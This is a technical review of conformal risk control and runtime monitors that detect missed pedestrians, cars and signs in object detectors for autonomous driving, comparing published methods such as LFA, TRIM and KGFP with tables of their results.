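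SeqCRC sets no limit on spurious detections. The proof of conformal risk control requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more permissive. Misses meet this condition, but the share of spurious boxes can go up or down as boxes are added. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition isn't needed if the method for choosing the setting is stable, which roughly means that adding one image hardly changes the chosen setting. Such a method could in principle limit spurious boxes, but no setting can make both errors rare if the detector's scores don't separate real objects from background.

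### An average over frames that resemble the calibration data

A 5% limit on the expected miss rate does not limit the miss rate in any particular frame. A detector could find everyone in 950 frames of a drive, miss everyone in the other 50, and have an average miss rate of 5%. If the 50 frames are consecutive and the camera takes ten per second, the detector misses everyone for five seconds, far longer than the one-second margin in the earlier braking example.

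Misses tend to come in runs because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. This similarity also undermines the calibration, because the proof requires the new image to be interchangeable with the calibration images, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A thousand frames from ten drives contain much less information about the next drive than a thousand frames from a thousand drives.

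Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much this matters for LiDAR detectors. They used a related method that limits the share of wrong boxes rather than misses, but also assumes independent data. They chose thresholds under one condition and tested them under another, such as near and far objects or clear weather and rain. When they treated every frame as independent, the share of wrong boxes demonstrably exceeded the limit for some thresholds at far distance and in rain. When they treated each recording as one unit, because its frames are dependent, neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough recordings to show that any limit was met. In rain, the AUROC of the uncertainty measure did not fall even though the threshold no longer worked, so AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

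One solution is to calibrate on whole environments. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a study of robot navigation, views each calibration environment from many positions and finds the smallest margin that must be added to the predicted boxes for them to enclose all the objects from all of these positions. Each environment thus contributes a single number, so it no longer matters that views of the same room resemble one another. This limits the rate of failures in new environments, whatever route the robot takes. The method requires many labelled environments, and the new ones must be of the same kind.

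### Separate thresholds for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues apply conformal risk control separately to each weather condition, using YOLOv8x. They count an object as found only if a box in the right group of classes overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5, so their loss measures actual misses. They set the limit on this loss at 20%.

| Images | Missed with a shared threshold | Missed with separate thresholds | Spurious boxes per image with separate thresholds |
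|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, real fog, rain, sand and snow | 25% in fog | 19% in each condition | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, driving at night | 28% to 36% | Within the 20% limit | 43 to 117 |

(For DAWN, the shared threshold came from all four conditions together. For BDD100K, it came from clear days.)

Separate calibration kept the miss rate within the limit, but at night it produced so many spurious boxes that a planner could hardly use the output. The 20% limit is also lenient, since it lets the detector miss one object in five. Separate calibration also requires the vehicle to identify the weather, and the researchers could not reliably recognise fog from the camera image. Even if the vehicle identifies fog correctly, the guarantee holds only if the fog on the road resembles the fog in the calibration images.

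Online conformal prediction does not need that assumption. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) describes a version that adjusts its limit after every observed error and so reaches the intended error rate in the long run, however the data change. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that guarantees for changing data generally hold only in the long run or with some tolerance. A more basic problem is that the method needs ground truth to detect errors, and a moving vehicle has none. After a miss, the method would treat the detector's output as correct.

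### Objects without a candidate

None of these methods can recover an object for which the detector has no candidate box. Taylor and colleagues found that 11% to 18% of the objects had no matching box even when they accepted every score down to 0.001. No threshold above 0.001 can therefore meet a limit of 5% or 10% for this detector on these images. In such a case, the original rule returns the most permissive setting, so developers have to check that the limit was attainable.

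Enlarging the boxes cannot help when the detector outputs no box. Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier method for railway signals that kept the confidence threshold at 0.3 and only added margins to the boxes. The method could not reach its target with two of the three detectors tested because some images with signals had no detections.

*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) treats such objects separately in training. Its method chooses how many of the highest-scoring boxes to report for each image. When training the part that makes this choice, it ranks objects last if no box covers them, so that the part does not learn to report long lists of boxes that still miss them. This training change reduces spurious boxes, but the objects remain undetected and still count in calibration and testing.

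## Can a monitor find the place where an object was missed?

Lowering the detector's threshold adds boxes all over the image. A monitor can instead search the places where the detector reported nothing and flag those that probably contain a missed object. The vehicle can then examine those places again or keep clear of them, which it cannot do after an alarm about a whole frame. This task is harder because the monitor must check many places in every image, and nearly all of them are empty.

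### Excited regions in the feature maps

Rahman and colleagues, whose threshold test appears in the previous section, built their traffic-sign monitor on an observation about activations. When their detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still contained "excited" regions with high activations, and one of these often lay over the sign. The other excited regions are "imposters", which have nothing to do with a missed sign. The monitor separates the two in four steps:

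1. Take one of the detector's feature maps, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with many numbers (channels) per cell, and keep only the highest number in each cell.
2. Mark the cells with high values and draw a box around each connected patch, leaving out areas where the detector reported a sign.
3. Stack 33 feature maps from the detector, which have 4,640 channels in total. For each excited region, record the highest value in every channel.
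4. Pass these 4,640 numbers to a small network that classifies the region as a missed sign or an imposter.

To train this network, the researchers compared the regions with ground truth. Regions that overlapped a real sign with an IoU of at least 0.5 counted as missed signs, and the rest counted as imposters.

They also built two baselines that re-examine the boxes the detector discarded. The first uses an image classifier trained on three groups of signs, and counts a discarded box as containing a sign if the classifier's output is stable under dropout. The second uses a classifier trained to separate discarded boxes that contain a sign from those that don't. The table gives each monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that pointed to a missed sign) at a monitor recall of 80%.

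| Belgian test images | Feature-map monitor | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.97% | 28.87% | 48.96% |
| Simulated rain | 89.07% | 12.7% | 40.8% |
| Simulated fog | 76.5% | 9.0% | 26.0% |

On German images, which neither the detector nor the monitor had been trained on, precision was 90.8% in normal weather, 83% in simulated rain and 79% in simulated fog.

The monitor got worse in fog by more than the drop in precision suggests, because there were also more than twice as many missed signs to find, which kept precision up. Based on the miss rates in the previous section, and assuming that every missed sign left an excited region, the monitor raised about 50 false alarms in normal weather and about 320 in fog on the same 1,850 scenes.

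The recall of 80% also overstates the share of missed signs that the monitor finds. Rahman and colleagues calculate it only from the regions that the monitor classifies, which leaves out any missed sign without an excited region. They say that excited regions are present "most of the time", but give no figure.

### Misses that leave no excited region

Traffic signs are probably an easy case because they are designed to stand out and have standardised shapes and colours. A pedestrian may be bending down, wearing a dark coat or standing half behind a van, so the activations over missed pedestrians should vary much more than those over missed signs.

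Distant objects are also hard to locate. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, each of the 64 cells in a row covers 20 pixels. With the camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 60 metres away is 28 pixels tall and perhaps 10 pixels wide, about half the width of a cell. Even if she affected the activations, no excited region could fit her closely.

Some larger objects also produce little activation in the detector. *FireRescue* (2025), a study of detection from drones at fire scenes, shows heat maps in which a small detector, YOLOv12n, had almost no activation over several fire trucks it missed. The heat maps cover only a few difficult scenes, and they were made with Grad-CAM, which highlights the activations that contributed to an output and may leave out others. Even so, a monitor that starts from regions of high activation would probably have nothing to classify in such a case. Miller and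 colleagues' suggestion to use region proposals as a warning signal has the same limit, since it needs a proposal over the object.

### A network trained on the detector's misses

Rahman and colleagues' monitor needs the detector's feature maps, which a supplier may not disclose. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, treat the detector as a black box. They train a second network that receives only the camera image and draws boxes around the cars that this particular detector is likely to miss.

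The training labels come from the detector's own errors. The researchers ran SSD, a one-stage detector, on KITTI images and kept only the cars it missed at an IoU threshold of 0.5. This left 13,265 missed cars in 5,184 images. Cars that SSD found counted as background, so the second network had to learn how missed cars differ from detected ones.

Two observations led to this design. For two detectors the researchers examined, more than 28% of misses matched none of the usual explanations, such as occlusion or small size, so a hand-written list of warning signs would not have covered them. Different detectors also tended to miss different objects in the same image, so each detector needs its own predictor, which a manufacturer would presumably have to retrain after updating the detector.

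The predictor uses MobileNet, a lightweight network, to extract features at several resolutions. Three branches then work on these features:

- The first marks the area that contains the missed cars. Its training target is the smallest rectangle around all of them, slightly enlarged.
- The second marks the centre of each missed car.
- The third estimates each car's height and width.

Missed cars cover only about 2% of the pixels, so a network could be right about most pixels by predicting no missed cars. The researchers therefore train the second branch only inside the area the first branch marks. At runtime, each centre with a score above 0.5 becomes a box, and non-maximum suppression removes duplicates.

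On the KITTI test images, the predictor found 88.10% of the missed cars with a precision of 81.95%. In roughly 780 images, it found 1,703 missed cars, overlooked about 230 and raised about 375 false alarms. Reducing the input from 720 by 300 pixels to 300 by 300 lowered both precision and recall by nearly 10%.

This test favoured the predictor in two ways. First, every image contained at least one missed car, so the result doesn't show how often the predictor would raise a false alarm when the detector had found every car. With a better detector, most images could be like that. Second, the predictor was trained on KITTI, whereas SSD was trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Any network trained on KITTI might have found many of the same missed cars.

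Yang and colleagues also added the predicted boxes to SSD's output, which raised average precision on KITTI by more than 50%. The gains were much smaller on datasets that neither network had been trained on. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 8.22% on nuScenes and 4.84% on images from a computer game.

### Body parts without a person

A detector may overlook a person behind a table even though her head and one arm are clearly visible. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, use this to check a person detector. They train a detector for eight body parts, including heads, hands and torsos, and compare its boxes with the person boxes:

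- If a body part lies mostly outside every person box, the detector has probably missed a person.
- If a person box contains no body part, it is probably spurious.

A threshold α sets the fraction of the part's box that must lie inside an object's box. If α is 0.5 and a head box covers 500 pixels, the monitor reports a miss unless at least 250 of those pixels lie inside a person box.

The researchers compared three arrangements. The baseline uses no body parts; a second person detector checks the original one. In the second arrangement, a separate part detector checks the person detector. In the third, a single network detects both people and parts, and the monitor compares the two sets of detections. They trained all the networks on the same set of about 13,500 photographs.

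The next table covers 11,691 COCO images, of which 27% to 34% contained a missed person. Each cell gives monitor recall, followed by the false-alarm rate calculated from the published counts.

| Type of detector | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for people and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% / 0.7% | 44% / 6.3% | 52% / 4.5% |
| YOLOX | 20% / 1.3% | 40% / 2.7% | 45% / 3.2% |
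| Cascade R-CNN | 3% / 0.3% | 42% / 5.6% | 52% / 6.2% |

The second person detector found very few misses, presumably because it was trained for the same task on the same images and so overlooked the same people. Looking for parts worked much better but still failed to flag about half of the images with a missed person.

The results for spurious boxes were weaker. With FCOS, the second person detector flagged 37% of the images that contained a spurious person, but more than half of its alarms were false. The part detector flagged 21%, with 28% of its alarms false. The single network's monitor flagged 6%. However, learning the body parts had already made that network a better person detector. The number of images with a spurious person fell from 1,478 to 943 with FCOS, and from 799 to 432 with YOLOX.

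### Subtracting the errors that a monitor adds

Schwaiger and colleagues also tested whether the monitor could point to the error. They summarise the result in a "balance", which subtracts the harm done by the monitor from its benefit:

- For misses, the balance is the number of missed people that the monitor locates, minus the number of body parts it reports where there is nobody.
- For spurious boxes, it is the number of spurious boxes that the monitor identifies, minus the number of real people it would wrongly discard.

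Suppose a monitor locates 300 missed people but also reports 80 nonexistent body parts. Its balance for misses is 300 − 80 = 220. If it also rejects 50 spurious boxes and 70 boxes around real people, its balance for spurious boxes is 50 − 70 = −20, and the system would do better without the check for spurious boxes.

The body-part check is useful mainly for misses. For these, the separate part detector had a positive balance, up to nine times that of the second person detector on COCO and up to five times on PASCAL VOC. For spurious boxes, the second person detector's balance was always negative, the separate part detector's was slightly above zero in all but one case, and the single network's was about zero.

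The balance has drawbacks. It gives a missed person the same weight as a falsely detected hand, although missing a person is usually far more dangerous. It also counts successes by person but errors by part, so four visible parts of one missed person count as one success, while four "parts" found on a statue count as four errors. It leaves out the misses that the monitor overlooks, which Dario and colleagues report separately as residual hazard.

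The overlap rule can make the monitor overlook missed people in crowds. If the detector misses a person standing close behind someone it has found, her head may lie inside the other person's box, and the monitor will raise no alarm. The rule is more helpful when a box is badly placed. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels too far to the right, most of her head and torso still lie inside it, so the monitor treats her as found.

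Small figures are a further problem because their parts are even smaller. The evaluation included only people whose boxes covered at least 2,247 pixels. A box of that size that is three times as tall as it is wide is about 82 pixels high, the height of a pedestrian about 21 metres from the camera in the earlier examples. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about pedestrians farther away, for whom an early warning would be most useful.

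### A second look with large vision models

A monitor could also use a model trained on far more images than the detector was. An open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO finds objects that a user describes in words, and SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta, outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase. A monitor could prompt such a model with "pedestrian" and raise an alarm for any pedestrian the detector did not report. Most of the evidence on how well this would work comes from related tasks.

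*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses SAM 3 to check the boxes that a detector reports, and flags those that SAM 3 does not confirm. It wrongly accepted 6.56% of unfamiliar objects and rejected 5.00% of the boxes that were supposed to contain familiar ones. Most of these rejections were due to detector errors, and only 0.27 percentage points came from real objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm. This is encouraging, but the detector had found all of these objects, and those it misses are probably harder for SAM 3 as well.

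On driving images, SAM 3 sometimes outlines an object but mislabels it. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, this happened with one in five construction vehicles, which SAM 3 usually labelled "truck". A wrong label matters less for a monitor than for a detector, because an unreported object in the lane is a reason for caution whatever it is called.

*Pro-Bench* (2026), a comparison of open-vocabulary models, reports that whether SAM 3 found an object depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, although it placed its boxes consistently when it did find one. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), researchers inserted computer-generated objects at random positions on the road, and Grounding DINO consistently overlooked them in certain areas of the image. These areas changed with the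 prompt and the model. A second model can therefore have blind spots of its own, but if they differ from the first model's, each model might detect objects that the other misses.

General vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text, have so far looked less suitable. *Dive into the Scene* (2026) tested two models from 2025 in a navigation environment. In 46.6% of the samples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B left out an object that was present, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 23.8%. They reported nonexistent objects in 2.3% and 4.6% of the samples, respectively. A monitor for missed objects needs to leave out few objects, even if it reports more nonexistent ones. Newer models may do better.

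These models can help with objects outside the detector's classes, such as the sofa that fell off a lorry. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) describes a system that names a hazard and then uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to match the name to a box. This matching still requires a box around the hazard.

Processing time limits which models a monitor can use. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves 33.3 milliseconds to process each one. In *Pro-Bench*, the fastest model, YOLO-World-S, needed 7.3 milliseconds but reached an average precision of only 0.14 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The most accurate model, SAM3-Lite, was also the slowest. On a mobile robot without a graphics processor, Grounding DINO took about 5 to 10 seconds per image, according to *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for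 Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026). That was acceptable for that robot, which ran the model once every 1.5 metres, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 70 to 140 metres in that time.

A machine can save time by sending only parts of the image to the larger model. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested this for mountain searches. A detector on board a drone selected the 16 most promising crops, and a larger model on the ground rescored them, so it could not find anyone outside those crops. With one onboard detector, recall rose by about 9 percentage points, but about half of the gain came from one of the 15 locations. With another detector, recall did not improve (from 47.5% to 46.7%), although false detections fell by more than half.

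### Choosing where to look

Choosing the crops is itself a problem, because a missed object has no box to enlarge. *RAMS* (2026) describes a system that switches to a stronger detector when the current one finds a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. On KITTI, the smallest detector found only 24.2% of these road users, so the researchers estimate that the system would keep using it in about 76% of the frames that contain one.

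Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner to choose the places instead. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run the detector on a small copy of the image, 320 pixels along its longer side. From the result, the planner chooses to keep its speed, slow down or brake hard.
2. Place a hypothetical vehicle at each point of a grid on the road, and check whether it would change the planner's choice.
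3. Run the detector again, at three times the resolution, on the part of the image that covers those points. Also re-examine the detected objects that led to the current choice, in case they are spurious or badly placed.
4. Let the planner choose again, and repeat the search if other places now matter.

In this planner, an object that requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s² makes the car slow down, and one that requires 3.5 m/s² makes it brake hard. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary object, these values correspond to distances of 96 and 28 metres. If the road seems clear, an unseen object anywhere in the car's path would matter, up to the planner's limit of 80 metres. If the car is already slowing down, only an object within about 28 metres would change its choice. If it is already braking hard, no further object would make a difference. (The actual method adds a margin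 to these distances.)

Among objects that required braking, the second look found 41% of those the first pass had missed on nuScenes, 51% on Argoverse 2 and 75% on Argoverse-HD. Looking at crops of the same size at random positions found only 8% to 18%. The whole procedure used about a quarter of the pixels needed to run the detector on the full image at the higher resolution. For pedestrians and cyclists alone, the second look found only 24% to 45% of those missed.

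The detector also missed most of the remaining nuScenes objects at the higher resolution, so looking in the right place could not help. In the main experiment, the method also searches only 1.2 metres to either side of the path's centre. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb would be outside this area until she stepped into the road.

### Why not improve the detector instead?

A monitor that can locate a missed pedestrian is in effect a pedestrian detector. One could add its boxes to the main detector's output, or train the main detector to find the same pedestrians, and a separate monitor would be unnecessary. The improved detector would still miss some people, as would the original detector with its monitor.

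Yang and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Their predictor greatly improved SSD on KITTI, but they did not compare it with SSD retrained on the same images. Retraining might have improved SSD as much, using one network instead of two. In Schwaiger and colleagues' experiments, training the person detector to learn body parts reduced its spurious boxes, while the monitor was of little use against them.

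Two detectors with different weaknesses can find more objects together than either can alone. Suppose each misses three of ten pedestrians. If they miss the same three, the second detector adds nothing, but if they miss different ones, at least one detector finds each pedestrian. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) measures this overlap by averaging the share of errors that all the detectors have in common. A low share helps only if the system can tell which detector is right when they disagree.

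The body-part experiments suggest that separate training does not provide this independence on its own. The second person detector was a separate network and caught almost no misses, whereas the single network that learned to detect people and body parts together caught the most. The benefit came from the different task, so developers could gain much of it by adding that task to the main detector, as long as the system still compares the two outputs.

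Checking can also be easier than detecting. *SAM 3* (2025) built its training data with the help of a yes-or-no check on whether every object in an image that matched a given phrase had been outlined. A monitor could answer a similar question without drawing an exact box. Yang and colleagues' predictor, for example, was more accurate when they accepted looser boxes. But a yes-or-no question can still be hard. Rahman and colleagues' second baseline also had to decide whether a discarded box contained a sign, and half of its alarms were false.

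The monitor's output can also have milder consequences than the detector's. The car may brake hard when the detector reports a pedestrian in the lane, but only slow down and check again when the monitor raises an alarm about a possible one. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm on weaker evidence. If the detector reported pedestrians on the same evidence, the car would brake unnecessarily too often. This advantage exists only if the vehicle has a mild response available.

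The fairest test of the objection would give the detector alone the same resources as the detector and monitor together. Pham Cong and colleagues come closest. They compared their second look with a single run of the same detector on the whole image at 512 pixels. The single run used more pixels in total, but the second look still found significantly more of the relevant objects that the first pass had missed. Rahman and colleagues and Yang and colleagues made no such comparison. Their monitors may be worth adding when a manufacturer cannot change the detector, but their results do not establish that a monitor is better than retraining when it can.

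## Can a monitor tell that a frame contains a miss?

A monitor that only flags whole frames has an easier task than one that must find the missed object, because its alarm is correct if the detector missed anything in the frame. Most monitors of this kind are small networks that take the detector's activations as input and estimate the probability that the frame is faulty. Researchers define a faulty frame in different ways, which changes what the monitor learns. Earlier monitors learned to recognise frames where the detector had low average precision, while newer ones learn to recognise frames with at least one missed object.

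### Predicting average precision for each frame

The team behind the traffic-sign monitor also built a frame monitor for cars and people. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2021), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, calculate the mean average precision (mAP) of each frame separately and call the frame a failure if the result is below a critical value. They choose this value so that a fixed percentage of the frames, the worst ones, count as failures. The monitor then works in three steps:

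1. Take the activations from the last layer of the detector's backbone, where each channel is a grid of numbers.
2. Calculate the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation of each channel.
3. Pass these numbers to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that the frame is a failure.

They used Faster R-CNN with a small and a large backbone on KITTI and on BDD100K, a driving dataset from the United States. The table gives the AUROC.

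| Detector and monitor trained on | Tested on | Small backbone | Large backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 |

The monitor ranked frames well on the dataset it was developed on. On the other dataset, its ranking ranged from equally good to hardly better than guessing. With the large backbone and no change of dataset, it flagged 66% of the failures on KITTI and 52% on BDD100K.

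A frame can have a high mAP even when the detector misses a pedestrian. Suppose a frame contains ten cars and four pedestrians, and the detector finds all of them except one pedestrian, with accurate boxes and no spurious detections. Average precision is 1 for cars and 0.75 for pedestrians, so the mAP is 0.875. With a critical value of 0.5, the frame counts as a success. Even if the missed pedestrian is the only one in the frame, the mAP is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is still not below the critical value.

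The mAP can also be low when the detector has found everyone. Rahman and colleagues follow the COCO procedure, which normally averages the score over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. If every box in a frame has an IoU of 0.68 with its object, the boxes pass four of the ten limits and the mAP is 0.4. The frame then counts as a failure, although the detector missed nobody by the usual standard.

Rahman and colleagues chose mAP because it covers misses, spurious detections and poor localisation together. That suits a monitor for general drops in quality, such as at night or in rain, but not one for single missed pedestrians. A companion study, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), calculates mAP over a window of several frames and treats values below 0.4 as critical. A brief miss affects this score even less than it affects the mAP of a single frame, though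 a tracker could often fill in such a miss anyway.

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, kept the mAP label, with a critical value of 0.5, but set the weakest activations to zero before passing the rest to a larger classifier. The share of activations removed hardly affected the AUROC but strongly affected the errors at the chosen threshold. With the detector FCOS on BDD100K, removing 75% gave an AUROC of 0.810 and left 11% of the faulty frames unflagged, while removing 85% gave 0.807 and left 35% unflagged.

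### Labels that count a single miss

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues dropped the mAP label in their 2024 study of LiDAR detectors, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*. They labeled a frame as faulty if the detector missed at least one object. An object counts as missed if no predicted box has an IoU above 0.7 with it.

They also tested which of the detector's layers a monitor should read. Camera monitors had usually read the last layer of the backbone. But a point cloud is mostly empty, and the later layers have a coarser grid, so the few points on a pedestrian may no longer stand out there. With the detector CenterPoint on nuScenes, a monitor that read a middle layer had an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.892 for the last layer. With PointPillars on KITTI, the figures were 0.837 and 0.804. Reading the data before it entered the backbone worked slightly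 better on KITTI (0.842), but the monitor then needed 54 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor instead of 5 to 9.

Three designs from 2026 use the same kind of label but differ in which numbers they take from the detector and what they add to them.

### LFA: attention over the detector's layers

LFA, which stands for layer feature attention, lets a network learn how much weight to give each layer. Keser and Knoll expected this to help because early layers record fine detail, such as the outline of a small or half-hidden object, while later layers record what kind of scene it is. The method has five steps:

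1. Take the activations from the four stages of the detector's backbone, which have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels.
2. Average each channel over the whole image, which turns each stage into a list of averages.
3. Convert the four lists into vectors of the same length.
4. Add a fifth vector, the classification token, which collects the result. An attention step compares the token with all five vectors, gives each a weight and adds the weighted mixture to the token.
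5. Pass the token to a small network that classifies the frame as faulty or sound.

The weights in step 4 are

α = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d)

Here q is a vector computed from the token, K contains one vector for each of the five inputs, and d is the length of each vector. Softmax turns the five comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1.

The averages in step 2 keep the monitor small but make a single person hard to detect. With the camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 30 metres away is 57 pixels tall and perhaps 20 wide, or about 0.12% of a 1,280 by 720 pixel image. If she raises a channel's activation from 1 to 10 where she stands, the average over the image rises only from 1 to 1.01. The maximum, which Rahman and colleagues also recorded, would rise to 10 unless something else in the scene activated the channel more strongly.

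Keser and Knoll trained a detector on one part of the driving data, then ran it on a second part to collect faulty and fault-free frames for LFA. They tested LFA on a third part. Keeping the second part separate matters because a detector usually makes fewer errors on its own training images. Keser and Knoll also merged the target classes into vehicles and people. The table compares LFA with LFR, a monitor that takes input only from the last stage of the backbone.

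| Detector and dataset | AUROC, LFA | AUROC, last stage only | Faulty frames not flagged, LFA | Faulty frames not flagged, last stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.912 | 0.891 | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.842 | 0.793 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.805 | 0.774 | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.716 | 0.697 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

LFA had the highest AUROC in all four cases. On BDD100K, however, it led another baseline by only 0.007 with DETR and 0.016 with Faster R-CNN, and Keser and Knoll do not report the spread over repeated runs. It is also unclear what that baseline was, because they describe it as using only the detector's confidence scores but cite Rahman and colleagues' monitor, which uses activations.

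Keser and Knoll don't report the false-alarm rate that goes with the low 3.1% in the last row, but the AUROC sets a lower limit on it. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.716 that flags 96.9% of the faulty frames must also flag at least 26% of the sound ones. If its ROC curve is concave, as is usual, that minimum rises to 54%.

Keser and Knoll also tested the extra layers without the attention step, on KITTI with Faster R-CNN. Joining the four lists gave an AUROC of 0.821, so the extra layers alone accounted for slightly more than half of the gain over the last stage. The attention step added the rest and reduced the share of faulty frames that went unflagged from 27% to 20%.

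The learned weights differed between datasets. The second stage had a weight of 0.50 on KITTI, and the third stage had a weight of 0.67 on BDD100K. The first stage had almost no weight on either dataset.

### TRIM: statistics from a short sequence

LFA judges each frame on its own. Yatbaz and colleagues designed TRIM to use several consecutive frames, because detection often deteriorates gradually, for example while a parked van hides more and more of a pedestrian. TRIM monitors CenterPoint in four steps:

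1. Read the activations of two early blocks in the detector's backbone, which have 128 and 256 channels.
2. For each channel, calculate the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 5 × 384 = 1,920 numbers per frame.
3. Combine the numbers from the current frame and the three before it. The frames are half a second apart, so the sequence covers 1.5 seconds.
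4. Pass the sequence to a small temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the time axis and never uses later frames. It outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current frame.

The label covers only road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, so a missed car behind the vehicle doesn't make the frame faulty. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 22,507 frames from 560 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 6,019 frames from 150 other scenes. They repeated the training three times with different random starting values.

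| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% monitor recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the 50 most similar sound training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM's statistics, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The last two monitors differ only in the number of frames, so the three extra frames explain the small improvement on these scenes. TRIM's AUROC was 0.736 on the scenes used to choose its settings, so changing the scenes affected the result more than adding the frames did. The spread Yatbaz and colleagues report reflects differences in the random starting values but not in the choice of scenes.

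Most of the benefit came from the first extra frame. In a version that also read a later layer, the AUROC rose from 0.679 with one frame to 0.694 with two and 0.697 with eight.

False alarms rise steeply as the required recall increases:

| Share of faulty frames flagged | Share of sound frames flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | At least 92% |

Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using TRIM as one source of evidence among several, not as an alarm on its own. (A later section works out what such rates mean for a moving vehicle.) TRIM does run quickly. Its temporal network takes 0.16 milliseconds on a CPU, and calculating the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a GPU.

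The choice of layer mattered more than the number of layers. The later layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.637, and adding it to the two early blocks reduced the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. This agrees with the team's earlier LiDAR study. LFA, by contrast, gave the earliest stage of its camera detectors almost no weight, so the best layer for one kind of sensor may not be the best for another.

### KGFP: the angle between two descriptions of an image

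LFA and TRIM use only numbers from the detector, so they have little to go on if an object faded early in the network. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, add a second network that examines the same image. Their monitor, KGFP, watches for people missed by the camera detector YOLOv8. The second network is DINO, a general vision model that learned from unlabelled images. KGFP works as follows:

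1. Take YOLOv8's feature maps at three resolutions, which serve to detect small, medium and large objects.
2. Run DINO on the image, which summarises it in 768 numbers.
3. Merge the three feature maps with attention layers, which also draw on DINO's summary.
4. Convert the merged features into a vector a of 64 numbers, and DINO's summary into a vector b of the same length.
5. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and raise an alarm if it is too low.

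The cosine is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The alarm threshold was 0.843, so KGFP accepts an image if the angle is smaller than about 33 degrees. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so meaningless input should cause an alarm by default. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the angle partly for this reason.

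Zimmermann and colleagues trained the encoders on COCO images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed a person, so that the two vectors align when it found everyone and diverge when it did not. YOLOv8 had learned from the same images, so it probably missed fewer people in them than it would in new ones. KGFP may therefore have had fewer misses to learn from.

The test used 2,693 other COCO images containing people. Zimmermann and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate, then measured YOLOv8's recall (the share of people it had found) in the images that the monitor accepted.

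| Monitor | AUROC | People found in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None (all images accepted) | – | 64.3% |
| GRAM | 0.525 | 65.4% |
| ViM | 0.533 | 65.5% |
| KNN | 0.543 | 65.1% |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 84.5% |

GRAM, ViM and KNN are out-of-distribution monitors. KNN, for example, measures how far an image's activations are from those of the fifth most similar training image. All three did little better than guessing, which fits the earlier argument that detectors often miss people in familiar scenes.

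The rise from 64.3% to 84.5% comes from rejecting images in which the detector missed a larger share of the people, not from finding more people. Suppose a set of images contains 100 people and the detector finds 64. If the monitor rejects images containing 60 of these people, 30 of whom the detector had found, the accepted images contain 40 people, 34 of them found, so recall in the accepted images is 85%. The machine still has to handle the rejected images, and the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted.

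The comparison with the out-of-distribution monitors favours KGFP because it learned from labelled examples of misses, while the other three learned only from images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two fairer comparisons that use the same labels. A set of classifiers given only DINO's summary reached 69.1%, and KGFP with an ordinary classifier in place of the angle reached 83.7%. The angle therefore contributed less than one percentage point, and most of the advantage came from the labels and from combining the two networks' features.

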